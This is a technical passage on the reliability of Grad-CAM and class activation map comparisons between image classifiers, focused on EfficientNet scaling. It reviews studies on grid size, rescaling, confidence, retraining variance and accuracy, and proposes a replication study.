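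In *CAMERAS*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) obtained finer maps without changing a network's weights. They fed a trained network several enlarged copies of a photograph, up to about 1,000 pixels a side, and collected the last layer's feature maps and gradients for each copy. They resized these to the original image's size and averaged them before computing the map. To test the maps, they counted how often the brightest point fell on the object. With ResNet-50, the rate rose from 90.4% for Grad-CAM to 94.2% for CAMERAS on one collection of everyday photographs, and from 57.3% to 69.9% on a harder one. Both methods used the same network, so the improvement can't come from better training or more layers.

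With VGG-16, however, the results barely changed, going from 86.6% to 86.2% and from 54.2% to 55.4%, so a finer grid allows more detail but doesn't guarantee it.

In Tan and Le's figure, the network scaled only in resolution has the finest grid, with almost twice as many cells as the compound network. Tan and Le nevertheless preferred the compound network's maps, so the grid can't explain that preference. It could still explain why the compound network's maps look more detailed than those of B0 and the networks scaled in depth or width.

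Differences in grid size are easy to control for by averaging the larger maps down to 7 × 7. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of a raw 14 × 14 map keeps the overall average the same, so the coarser map still accounts for the class score. A 10 × 10 map needs a weighted average, because each new cell covers parts of several old ones, but this also preserves the overall average. If the compound network's map still covered more of the relevant objects at 7 × 7, the grid would not be the reason. Comparing B0 with the width-scaled network needs no adjustment, because they have the same input size, grid and receptive field.

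### How small an object can a map locate?

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues turned the effect of the grid into a rule. If an object covers a share ρ of the image and the grid has N cells, the object occupies about

n = ρ × N

cells. A map has one value per cell, so no choice of channel weights can show where in a cell a small object lies. When a program enlarges the map in the usual way, the brightest point falls at the centre of a cell. An object narrower than a cell can lie between two centres, and the peak then misses it however well the method works.

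Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues conclude that an object should span at least two cells in each direction, or about four cells. This is better understood as a rule of thumb than as a geometric requirement, because any square one cell wide already contains a cell centre. By this rule, an object must cover 8.2% of the image on a 7 × 7 grid, 4.0% on a 10 × 10 grid and 2.0% on a 14 × 14 grid.

They tested the rule by combining maps from the last layer with maps from an earlier layer that has a finer grid. With EfficientNet-B0 on everyday photographs, this raised the share of maps that peaked on the object by 21.4 percentage points when the object covered less than 5% of the image, and by 1.0 point when it covered more than 35%. On brain scans, they used EfficientNet-B1, whose last grid is 8 × 8, and added a 30 × 30 layer.

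| | Glioma | Meningioma | Pituitary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the image | 3.86% | 4.66% | 1.41% |
| Cells on the 8 × 8 grid | 2.47 | 2.98 | 0.90 |
| Cells on the 30 × 30 grid | 34.7 | 41.9 | 12.7 |
| Peak on the tumour, last layer only | 14.6% | 53.4% | 7.3% |
| Peak on the tumour, both layers | 23.6% | 75.1% | 27.7% |

The average pituitary tumour is smaller than one cell of the last grid, and adding the finer layer nearly quadrupled the share of correct peaks for these tumours. The other tumours fit the rule less well. Meningiomas gained slightly more percentage points than pituitary tumours, despite occupying three times as many cells. Gliomas and meningiomas occupy similar numbers of cells, but the peak fell on a meningioma more than three times as often as on a glioma. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore treat the number of cells as an upper limit on precision,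 not a prediction of it.

Adding a finer layer can also make a map worse. Across all the everyday photographs, the combined maps had less of their brightness inside the object and overlapped less with its box, but both measures improved for smaller objects. The effect switched from improvement to decline at an average object size between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, close to the predicted four. On the brain scans, adding the finer layer to a method with one weight per channel lowered the share of correct peaks from 20.49% to 18.74%.

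These tests used earlier layers of one network, while the grids in Tan and Le's figure come from the last layer and are finer because the inputs are larger. The limit set by cell size applies in both cases, but the gains may not carry over. The limit matters more when the object is small. An object that fills 44% of the picture, the average in the everyday photographs, covers more than 20 cells even on B0's grid, while a single loaf on a bakery shelf may cover less than one.

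### Stretching each map to its own range

Most programs rescale each map to its own range, so the same colour can stand for different amounts of evidence in two networks. Suppose B0's map peaks at 5 and the compound network's map peaks at 20, and both have a value of 4 over the counter in a bakery. Dividing each map by its maximum gives the counter a brightness of 80% on B0's map and 20% on the compound network's. The compound network would seem to make little use of the counter, although both maps had the same value there before rescaling.

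Rescaling a map to its own maximum also makes brightness depend on how coarse the grid is. Suppose the four cells in the left half of a picture have values of 12, 4, 4 and 4, and the four in the right half each have a value of 2. Averaging each half gives a coarser map with values of 6 and 2. The right half's brightness is 17% of the maximum on the fine map and 33% on the coarse one. With Zhou and colleagues' threshold of 20% of the maximum, the box would cover the left half on the fine map and the whole picture on the coarse map, even though both maps describe the same evidence.

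Averaging over larger cells lowers a sharp peak, so the rest of the map looks brighter by comparison. A finer grid therefore tends to make the bright region look smaller and more precise. This makes a network look better if researchers praise it for detail, and worse if they praise it for covering whole objects.

Printing the raw values on one shared colour scale wouldn't be enough, because separately trained networks may differ by the kind of shift that Oh and Noh describe, which changes the maps but not the probabilities. A difference map between two classes avoids this and also gives the values a common unit. For classes A and B, with maps M and biases b,

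log(p_A / p_B) = average of (M_A − M_B) + b_A − b_B

where p is the probability of each class and log is the natural logarithm. In any network with average pooling and one linear layer, raising the difference map by 1 in every cell multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.7. Researchers could draw these difference maps for all five networks on one colour scale, with zero in the middle. Equal colours would then mean equal evidence for the same area of the picture. A single cell would still count for less on a finer grid, because a 14 × 14 map has four times as many cells as a 7 × 7 one.

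*CAPE* offers another common scale. It adds the bias to every cell and applies softmax across the classes in that cell, so each value is a probability between 0 and 1 and the colours are comparable. This also cancels any shift that all classes share. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, class B's map becomes 0.02 in the top left cell and 0.88 in the other three. These values average 0.67, but the network's probability for class B is 0.62, so the map no longer accounts exactly for the network's output.

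### Receptive field and depth

Extra layers widen the area each cell can respond to, and in a larger input the same number of pixels covers less of the scene. The table applies Araujo and colleagues' formula to the five networks, assuming the number of blocks at each stage is rounded up, as in TensorFlow's code.

| Network | Receptive field | Input width | Receptive field divided by input width |
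|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 851 pixels | 224 pixels | 3.8 |
| Width × 2 | 851 pixels | 224 pixels | 3.8 |
| Depth × 4 | 3,695 pixels | 224 pixels | 16.5 |
| Compound | 1,407 pixels | 299 pixels | 4.7 |
| Resolution × 2 | 851 pixels | 448 pixels | 1.9 |

In every network, the receptive field is wider than the picture, so the useful comparison is between the smaller central areas that have real influence on a cell. If that area follows the same order, each cell in the network scaled in depth combines evidence from a large part of the scene, and the grid is coarse, so its maps should look broad and smooth. In the network scaled in resolution, each cell draws on a small part of the scene and the grid is fine, so its maps may pick out fragments of an object.

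This prediction from the networks' geometry resembles Tan and Le's description of the other networks' maps, some of which lack detail while others miss objects. Confirming the prediction would require measuring the area of real influence in these five networks.

Widening the receptive field to suit larger images is part of Tan and Le's case for compound scaling, so the receptive field is not just a source of error in the comparison. A network with wider receptive fields may use more of the scene. But a broad bright area could mean either that the network is using everything beneath it or that many neighbouring cells are responding to the same small object.

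Covering parts of the photograph can separate these explanations. If covering one loaf darkens a bright area several cells wide, the whole area depended on that loaf. Researchers can also cover the same share of the scene for each network and measure the change in the log odds of the class. This measure doesn't depend on the map grid. They would need to try several kinds of covering, since a grey square may itself disrupt one network more than another.

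### The size of objects in pixels

A duck's head that is 40 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image is 53 pixels wide in a 299-pixel image and 80 in a 448-pixel image. The filters are still 3 or 5 pixels wide, so at any given layer a filter covers less of the head in a larger image. A channel that responds to a whole head in a small image might respond only to the beak or an eye in a large one, which would make the map highlight parts of the object more than the whole.

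Training on larger images can compensate, because the network can learn different patterns, but enlarging the images after training doesn't allow this. Jalwana and colleagues' method therefore leaves out any enlarged copy that changes the predicted class. Enlarging a photograph also makes both the grid finer and the objects larger, so their results can't separate the two effects.

Averaging the map of an enlarged photograph down to 7 × 7 would remove the finer grid, but the objects in the network's input would still be larger. To keep the objects the same size in pixels, researchers could instead choose photographs in which the duck takes up half as much of the frame's width for the 448-pixel network as for the 224-pixel one. The duck would then have more background around it, so they would have to check that the extra background wasn't affecting the result.

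### Confidence

More accurate networks often give the correct class a higher probability, and a Grad-CAM map of the probability fades as the network becomes almost certain, as in Cai's axolotl example. Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022), in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, illustrate the underlying problem with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, so a method based on the gradient gives x no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1.

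The probability a network gives a class can greatly affect the map. In a network with two classes and no biases, Cai's formula gives a map of p × (1 − p) times the difference between the two classes' maps, where p is the probability of the class being mapped. That difference averages log(p / (1 − p)). The resulting map therefore averages 0.20 in a network that gives the class a probability of 0.9, and 0.007 in one that gives it 0.999. The second average is almost 30 times smaller, although the second network has much stronger evidence for the class.

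On a shared colour scale, the more confident network's map would look almost blank. Giving each map its own scale makes the faint map as bright as the other, but it also magnifies any rounding errors in the faint map by the same factor. Researchers can avoid this by taking gradients of the class score, which has no maximum.

Lucas and colleagues warn that the same problem can arise inside a network. In an EfficientNet, the gradient of the class score can't fade at the last grid, because only pooling and a linear layer follow it. The gradient can fade at earlier layers, because the squeeze-and-excitation steps that follow them multiply channels by factors between 0 and 1, and a factor close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to small changes in its input.

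To fix this, Lucas and colleagues start from a baseline, such as a black image, and gradually change it into the photograph. At each step, they multiply the gradient by the change in the feature-map value, then add up the results. For the function above, this gives x a credit of 1, which matches the rise in the output. But it also changes what the map means, because on B0's last grid it multiplies each channel's usual weight by the rise in that channel's average between the baseline and the photograph. Channels that respond over a wide area then count for more, much as they do in Ablation-CAM.

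Tan and Le describe their maps as class activation maps, which use the classifier's weights and don't fade this way. The problem mainly affects later comparisons that apply Grad-CAM to probabilities.

### What if one network gets the class wrong?

A comparison must also fix the class that each map explains. Kim and colleagues define the map for the true class in *Keep CALM*, while Oh and Noh use the predicted class. The two choices give the same map only when the network classifies the image correctly. B0 misclassifies 22.7% of ImageNet's validation images, so it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one of two random images wrong. The other four networks in Tan and Le's figure make mistakes too.

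A less accurate network's map can look worse whether it explains the predicted class or the true class. Suppose B0 mistakes the bakery for a grocery store. A map for the predicted class explains "grocery store" and may highlight the shelves instead of the bread. A map for the true class explains "bakeshop", which B0 scored lower. If only a few cells support that class, clipping leaves a small patch, and rescaling gives it full brightness. In both cases, the map may look odd only because of a mistake that the accuracy figures already count.

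Oh and Noh's results for ordinary class activation maps on ImageNet show how much labels can affect a comparison. A common measure counts an image as correct only if both the predicted label and the box are right. Another ignores the predicted label and uses only the box drawn from the map for the true class.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Lead of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 66.56% | 73.89% | 7.33 points |
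| Correct label and box | 43.13% | 47.69% | 4.56 points |
| Correct box for the true class | 59.54% | 60.80% | 1.26 points |

ResNet-50 seems clearly better at locating objects when the score also requires a correct label, but most of its lead disappears without that requirement. The two networks differ in more than size, so these figures don't measure the effect of scaling. They do show that a more accurate network can seem to have much better maps mainly because it labels more images correctly.

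Researchers could first compare maps for images that all the networks classify correctly. This removes the problem but also leaves out the images that explain a gain in accuracy. For images on which the networks disagree, researchers could print two maps per network, one for the true class and one for the wrong answer, and the difference between them. If B0's bread cells support "bakeshop" as strongly as the compound network's do, but its shelf cells support "grocery store" more strongly, then overlooking the bread did not cause B0's error.

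### Would the same network give the same map after retraining?

Training starts from random weights or shows the images in a random order, so two runs of the same design end with different weights. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, measured how much this affects the maps. For both pneumothorax and pneumonia detection on chest radiographs, they trained an InceptionV3 network twice and a DenseNet-121 once. They compared the maps with a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no common structure.

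For each of eight methods, they compared the maps from two versions of InceptionV3, and the maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. A method passed a comparison if the similarity was above 0.5. They also compared the outputs of two networks trained directly to locate the disease. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM and each classifier's AUROC.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, InceptionV3, one run | 0.889 | 0.936 |
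| AUROC, InceptionV3, another run | 0.907 | 0.940 |
| AUROC, DenseNet-121 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| Grad-CAM similarity, two runs of InceptionV3 | below 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM similarity, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 | below 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Similarity of Grad-CAM maps for different images, one network | 0.435 | 0.542 |
| Similarity of two networks trained to locate the disease | 0.976 | 0.802 |

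For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM failed both tests. Arun and colleagues list five methods whose maps were more similar between two runs than between two architectures, and Grad-CAM isn't one of them. So changing the architecture had no clear effect on Grad-CAM's maps beyond that of retraining. Someone who compared one map from each architecture could easily have attributed a difference to the architecture that another training run would also have produced.

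For pneumonia, Grad-CAM passed both tests, and its maps were more similar between two runs than between architectures. But the 0.5 threshold is low here, because one network's maps of randomly paired radiographs had an average similarity of 0.542. Two networks' maps of the same patient could therefore pass while being no more alike than maps of different patients. Lungs appear in about the same place on every chest radiograph, which may explain much of this similarity.

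The coarse grid may add to the variation. Arun and colleagues point out that both architectures produced 10 × 10 maps, so a change in one cell can alter a large area once the map is enlarged. The very high agreement for pneumothorax between the networks trained to locate the disease is less impressive than it looks, because a pneumothorax usually covers a small part of the image. Two outputs that are blank almost everywhere will agree closely even if both miss it.

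An earlier, shorter study by the same group, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), seems more favourable to Grad-CAM. It also found considerable differences between the maps of two separately trained InceptionV3 networks on pneumonia radiographs, but across architectures, Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar of the methods tested. The two findings are compatible because a method can vary less than the others and still vary a lot. Grad-CAM's maps are also smooth, so they can reach high similarity more easily than maps from methods that assign a separate value to every pixel.

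Maps may differ between runs because the maps are wrong or because the networks, despite similar accuracy, really rely on different parts of a radiograph. In either case, one map from each network can't show which differences come from the scaling method.

Training settings can also make the maps differ. Dropout sets random values to zero during training, which helps keep a network from memorising the training images. Tan and Le raised the dropout rate from 0.2 for B0 to 0.5 for B7 because larger networks need more of this protection. A classifier trained with more dropout can depend less on any single channel, so it might spread its weights over more channels and produce broader maps, even if depth, width and resolution stay the same. Tan and Le don't give the dropout rates for the five networks in their figure. A comparison of scaling methods would have to use the same rate for every network,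 or test how much the rate affects the maps.

To measure the effect of retraining, researchers could train each network five times. For any two scaling methods, this gives 20 pairs of networks that share a method and 25 pairs that don't. They could put all the maps on the same grid and scale, then compare the typical difference between maps from the same method with the typical difference between maps from different methods. If the two are about equal, the maps are not evidence that the scaling method matters.

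## What do measured comparisons between networks find?

Tan and Le compared five networks' maps by eye on two photographs. Studies that measured maps from different networks on hundreds or thousands of images find that the maps don't improve steadily as networks get larger or more accurate. These studies don't cover compound scaling, so they can't settle whether Tan and Le were right about their own networks.

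### Network size and overlap with the object

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) trained 11 networks on three image collections and measured how well the networks' heat maps matched masks of the animal or the disease. Four ResNets with 18 to 101 layers and three DenseNets with 121 to 201 layers started from random weights. The other four networks started from weights learned on other images: a ResNet-50 from ImageNet, a DenseNet-121 from chest radiographs, and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, from a larger version of ImageNet.

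Cedro and Chlebus trained each network three times with different random seeds and drew 200 test images per seed. They made five kinds of map for each image. One was Grad-CAM, and three others (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP) used gradients to give every pixel a value. The fifth, Feature Permutation, swapped patches of 16 × 16 pixels between images and measured how much the network's performance changed.

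Their main score is Relevance Rank Accuracy. If the mask contains K pixels, the score is the share of the map's K brightest pixels that lie inside the mask. For example, if the mask contains 10,000 pixels and 4,000 of the map's 10,000 brightest pixels lie inside it, the map scores 0.4. A random ranking of the pixels scores, on average, the share of the image that the mask covers. That is 0.297 for the pet photographs and 0.014 for radiographs of pneumothorax, so a score of 0.3 would be close to chance for the pets but far above chance for pneumothorax.

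The table gives the scores for Grad-CAM.

| Network | Weights (millions) | COVID-19 radiographs | Pets | Pneumothorax radiographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.258 | 0.368 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 0.219 | 0.360 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 0.229 | 0.373 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 0.253 | 0.411 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 23.5 | 0.266 | 0.458 | 0.017 |
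| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 0.221 | 0.383 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-169 | 12.5 | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 0.323 | 0.368 | 0.017 |
| DenseNet-121, pretrained on radiographs | 6.9 | 0.349 | 0.357 | 0.020 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 85.5 | 0.195 | 0.313 | 0.009 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 302.8 | 0.203 | 0.315 | 0.016 |
| Random ranking | | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.014 |

On the pets, ResNet-101 scored 0.043 higher than ResNet-18. The standard deviation between training runs was about 0.03 for ResNet-18 and 0.02 for ResNet-101, so with three runs of each network, the difference has a standard error of about 0.02. A gap of this size could easily be chance.

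Those two networks also differ in more than depth. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 use a different kind of block from the two smaller ResNets and have 2,048 feature maps on the last grid instead of 512. Only two pairs differ in depth alone. From 18 to 34 layers, the score fell by 0.008 on the pets and 0.039 on the COVID-19 radiographs, but from 50 to 101 layers, it rose by 0.038 on the pets and 0.024 on the radiographs.

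Pretraining made more difference on the pets than depth did, raising ResNet-50's score from 0.373 to 0.458. But across all the datasets and kinds of map, pretraining made a significant difference in only 30 of 60 tests, with 15 favoring the pretrained networks and 15 favoring the ones trained from scratch.

A high overlap didn't require an especially good classifier. On the COVID-19 radiographs, the pretrained DenseNet-121 had the highest Grad-CAM overlap, 0.349, even though it never met the researchers' criterion for having finished training. Its AUROC of 0.98 was also the lowest of the 11 networks on that dataset, although the others were only slightly better.

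The transformers' scores are hard to interpret. Cedro and Chlebus took the maps from a normalisation layer that follows the last attention step. As Chapagai and colleagues pointed out, the patch tokens can no longer affect the class token at that stage, so Grad-CAM gets almost no signal from which to build a map. Scores barely above chance may reflect the choice of layer more than the size of the transformer.

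### What the statistical tests show

Cedro and Chlebus also used Dual-Polarity Precision, which averages the share of a map's positive values that fall inside the mask and the share of its negative values that fall outside. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so it can score at most 0.5. The researchers compare Grad-CAM's scores with a baseline of zero, but an evenly bright map would score half the mask's share of the image, or about 0.149 on the pets. The four ResNets trained from scratch scored between 0.174 and 0.197, only modestly better than an evenly bright map.

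Three datasets, three families of networks, five kinds of map and two scores give 90 tests of whether size matters.

| Result | Tests |
|---|---|
| No significant difference between sizes | 48 |
| Significant difference, largest network best | 11 |
| Significant difference, a smaller network as good or better | 31 |

The largest network in its family came first in 11 of the 42 significant tests. If size had no bearing on the order, it would come first in about 14, because the families have only four, three and two members. The count is therefore no evidence that size helps, and only weak evidence that it hurts.

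Large networks did somewhat better with Grad-CAM than with the other methods. Six of the Grad-CAM tests on the COVID-19 radiographs and pet images were significant, and the largest network came first in four of them. These four results amount to two findings, one for ResNet-101 on the pets and one for DenseNet-201 on the radiographs, because the two scores measure the same maps. Among the ResNets on the radiographs, the smallest network came first. The differences were small. The choice of ResNet accounted for about 1% of the variation in the ranked Grad-CAM scores on the pets, and the choice of DenseNet accounted for at most 5% on the radiographs.

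The tests pool 600 images from three training runs as if each image were an independent test of the network design, so a difference between runs can look like an effect of size. They also don't pair two networks' scores on the same image, so the large variation in difficulty between photographs can hide a real difference between the networks.

Every input was a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels, so all the ResNets and DenseNets had the same 7 × 7 grid. This removes one source of unfairness, but it means the study didn't test resolution or compound scaling. It didn't test width alone either. The larger networks were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones. On the pets, the ResNets trained from scratch all had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99. Tan and Le's compound network was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than B0, and Cedro and Chlebus's results can't show what happens to the maps when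 scaling brings a gain like that.

On the pneumothorax radiographs, the networks had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.87, yet Grad-CAM's scores stayed near chance. The researchers suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the masks, but also note that the masks are small. An average mask covers 709 pixels, fewer than the 1,024 beneath a single cell of the 7 × 7 grid, so Grad-CAM could hardly have scored well even if the networks used the right evidence. The pixel-level methods reached 0.033, more than twice chance but still very low.

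The researchers also tested how much the maps depend on the trained weights by replacing the weights in ten randomly chosen layers. Their score was 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the old and new maps, so a higher score means the maps changed more. For Grad-CAM on the pets, ResNet-18 scored 0.619 and ResNet-101 scored 0.575, but these scores aren't directly comparable because ten layers are a much larger share of ResNet-18. Comparing two ResNet-50s avoids this problem. The one trained from scratch scored 0.593 and the pretrained one scored 0.904, so the pretrained network's maps depended more on what it had learned.

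### Do more accurate networks have wider maps?

Cai found a large gain in accuracy in tests on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Cai also measured the total brightness of each Grad-CAM map, on a scale where 100 means the whole map is at full brightness.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Total brightness of Grad-CAM maps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 38.84 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 38.42 |
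| ResNet-101 | 77.38% | 38.43 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.32% | 38.22 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.69% | 25.98 |

Accuracy rose by 8.6 points from the smallest ResNet to the largest, but the brightness of the maps hardly changed. EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-101 are almost equally accurate, but B0's maps were about a third dimmer. A network's design seems to affect the breadth of its maps far more than depth or accuracy does.

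Cai used one trained copy of each network but averaged the results over 50,000 images, so chance in the choice of photographs should have little effect. The images were again 224 pixels wide, so all five networks had a 7 × 7 grid. The figures are evidence against a general rule that more accurate networks use more of the image. They don't measure whether the bright regions were better placed, since those regions could move from the background to the object without the map becoming brighter overall.

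### Equal accuracy, different maps

Two networks can be equally accurate and still have very different Grad-CAM maps. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained networks to sort images of semiconductor wafers into nine defect patterns, training each design three times. A ResNet-18 with CBAM attention modules and a DenseNet-121 both reached a balanced accuracy of about 90.1%, which is the average of the accuracies for the nine classes.

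The two networks' maps were rarely brightest in the same quarter of the wafer. The ResNet's maps were bright in the upper left for every class, and the DenseNet's were usually bright in the lower left or lower right. Neither network's maps followed the defects, as the average correlation between a map and the defective pixels was only 0.037 for the ResNet and 0.015 for the DenseNet.

The images were only 64 pixels wide. The usual versions of both networks shrink an image by a factor of 32, which would leave a 2 × 2 grid with one cell for each quarter of the wafer. The disagreement could then be only about which of the four cells had the highest value. This is an extreme example, but it shows that a difference between two maps may reveal little about the two networks.

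Jia and colleagues then applied one method, RISE, to every network. RISE hides random parts of an image thousands of times and gives a pixel more credit if the network is confident when it is visible. It needs no feature maps or gradients, so it works the same way on any classifier. The researchers scored the maps with the deletion test, where a lower score is better, and tried two ways of removing pixels. For ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, they replaced Grad-CAM with Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers.

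| Network | Usual map, pixels set to zero | Usual map, pixels blurred | RISE, pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with CBAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |

With RISE, the large differences between networks mostly disappeared. Jia and colleagues conclude that those differences came from how each map was computed from its network, not from what the networks had learned. This is a good reason to check any comparison with a method that treats all networks alike. But similar deletion scores don't show that the networks use the same pixels, since RISE could find a different decisive region in each.

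The ranking also depended on how the researchers removed pixels. ViT-Tiny's maps were the best by far when pixels were set to zero, but nearly the worst when pixels were blurred.

RISE also isn't a neutral standard for every task. On photographs of manufactured objects, it did worse than Grad-CAM in the deletion test, where lower is better, for both convolutional networks (0.886 against 0.413 for the ResNet and 0.938 against 0.671 for the DenseNet). On the same photographs, the least accurate network again had the maps that overlapped best with the defects. ViT-Tiny had the lowest balanced accuracy of the four networks (87.2%, against 91.9% to 94.4%), but its usual maps had an intersection over union of 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the others. Jia and colleagues trained each network only once for this part, so the ranking may not hold in other runs.

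### Do more accurate networks use what people use?

An older and much broader comparison, *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022), tested whether 84 networks rely on the parts of ImageNet images that people consider important. Its main evidence about people came from ClickMe, an online game in which a player marks the important parts of a photograph while a VGG-16 network tries to recognise the object from those parts alone. The game had produced maps for 196,499 images, and the researchers used those from ImageNet's validation set.

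For each network, the researchers computed how strongly the output responds to each pixel, ranked the pixels by that response, and correlated the ranking with the human one. Maps from one half of the players had a correlation of 0.66 with maps from the other half, so the researchers divided each network's correlation by 0.66 to express it as a share of the agreement between people.

DenseNet-121 had the highest agreement, at 38% (a raw correlation of about 0.25). Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% top-1 accuracy, had 22% agreement, the same as BagNet-33, whose accuracy is 63%.

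Players mostly marked the middle of the picture, so as a control, Fel and colleagues averaged all the human maps and used the result for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people better than this average map did.

The trend is a poor guide to the effect of size alone, because the 84 networks also differ in design, training data and training method. The maps were pixel-level gradients, not class activation maps, and newer designs may simply have noisier gradients. But another of the researchers' experiments doesn't depend on heat maps. They showed 199 people photographs in which only some of the important pixels were visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. The networks did the same task. BagNet-33, one of the less accurate networks, was again the closest match to people, this time in how its accuracy rose as more pixels appeared.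 *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates this trade-off between accuracy and agreement with people.

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to match the human maps while learning to classify. For a vision transformer, agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy rose by 4%. For EfficientNet-B0, agreement also rose a lot, but accuracy hardly changed. This is the closest test so far, on Tan and Le's own baseline network, of the idea behind their figure. It suggests that B0 can respond to regions that people judge more relevant without becoming much more accurate.

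### Measuring reliance on the object without a map

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, directly measured how much networks depend on the object and on the background. They collected masks for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as bird, truck and ship. They added random noise to either the object or the background and recorded how often the network still classified the image correctly. They ran 350,000 trials per network, using about 5,000 test images, seven noise strengths and ten repetitions of each.

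A network that copes well with noise loses little accuracy in either case, so the raw gap between the two accuracies isn't a fair comparison. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the largest gap possible for a network with the same average accuracy under noise:

relative foreground sensitivity = (B − F) / (2 × min(A, 1 − A))

Here B is the accuracy with noise in the background, F is the accuracy with noise on the object, and A is the average of the two. A positive sensitivity means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise in the background. Suppose one network scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object. Its average is 80%, and its sensitivity is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Another network scores 70% and 50%. The gap is still 20 points, but the average is 60%, so the sensitivity is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

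Larger networks were generally more robust to noise, especially among transformers, so without the correction they could seem to depend less on both the object and the background. The training method affected how much networks relied on the object relative to the background. ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to fool a network, relied relatively more on the background than ordinary ResNets did. Networks that learned by comparing images, or images and text, also depended relatively less on the object.

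All the networks were more than 90% accurate on the clean test images, so these differences don't simply reflect how well each one could do the task. The results also varied by class, and for photographs of birds and ships, noise in the background often did more harm than noise on the object. Moayeri and colleagues also found that looking at heat maps alone didn't reveal the trends seen in the noise test.

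### How to repeat the EfficientNet comparison

No published study seems to repeat Tan and Le's comparison of scaling methods with measurements, though the search was limited and may have missed one. The studies above provide most of what such a study would need.

Researchers would train B0 and its four enlarged versions five times each, with the same dropout rate and number of passes through the training data. The five networks use a total of 7.7 billion operations per image, so the 25 runs would use 38.5 billion, about as much as a single B7 at 37 billion.

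The researchers would draw several hundred photographs at random from ImageNet's validation set. Before anyone sees a heat map, annotators would outline whatever helps to identify the class. They would follow a written rule for scenes such as the bakeshop, where several things could count as relevant. ClickMe's maps, where they exist, could provide a second check on the outlines.

The maps for all 25 networks would compare the photograph's true class with the same wrong class. The researchers would first average the raw difference maps down to 7 × 7 cells, so that a finer grid gives no advantage, and then set negative values to zero.

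The main measure would be the enrichment ratio that Chapagai and colleagues used for the chest, applied to the remaining positive evidence and the mask. An evenly bright map would score 1, and the central blob from Choe and colleagues' study would be a second baseline.

This measure gives a high score to a map that puts all its evidence on one loaf of bread. Tan and Le also claimed that their network captured more of the objects, and testing that claim requires a measure of coverage. Relevance Rank Accuracy would work because it selects the map's brightest cells, as many as the mask fills, so a map has to be bright over the whole mask to get a full score. For photographs with several objects, researchers could also count how many of the objects contain at least one selected cell.

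Averaging the maps to 7 × 7 removes fine detail, so the claim about "object details" needs a test that doesn't use the map. In an occlusion test, researchers could cover the object, equal areas of the background, and small parts such as a beak or a single loaf, and measure how far the log odds of the true class fall each time. They would need several kinds of cover, since Jia and colleagues found that blurring pixels instead of setting them to zero could reverse a ranking. They could also use Moayeri and colleagues' formula to correct for some networks coping better with any damage.

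Adding noise to individual pixels would give the network with the smaller input an easier test. If researchers add noise to a 448-pixel image and shrink the result to 224 pixels, each new pixel averages four old ones, which halves the strength of the noise. Covering patches that are each a fixed fraction of the image's width avoids this problem.

**Blind rating.** Tan and Le's claim rests on how the maps look, so people should judge that too, without knowing which network made which map. Raters would see two maps of the same photograph in random order, on the same grid and colour scale, and choose the one that covers more of the relevant objects. If a proportion p of the choices favour one network, the number of photographs needed to estimate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

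n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Estimating a preference of 60% with a margin of 10 points takes 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01, or about 92 photographs. Even then, the interval would run from 50% to 70% and only just exclude an even split. The table shows the number needed for stricter aims.

| Aim, if the true preference is 60% | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Estimate it to within 10 points | 92 |
| Do so for three comparisons at once, with 95% confidence in all of them | 138 |
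| Have an 80% chance of showing that it differs from 50% | 194 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | 369 |

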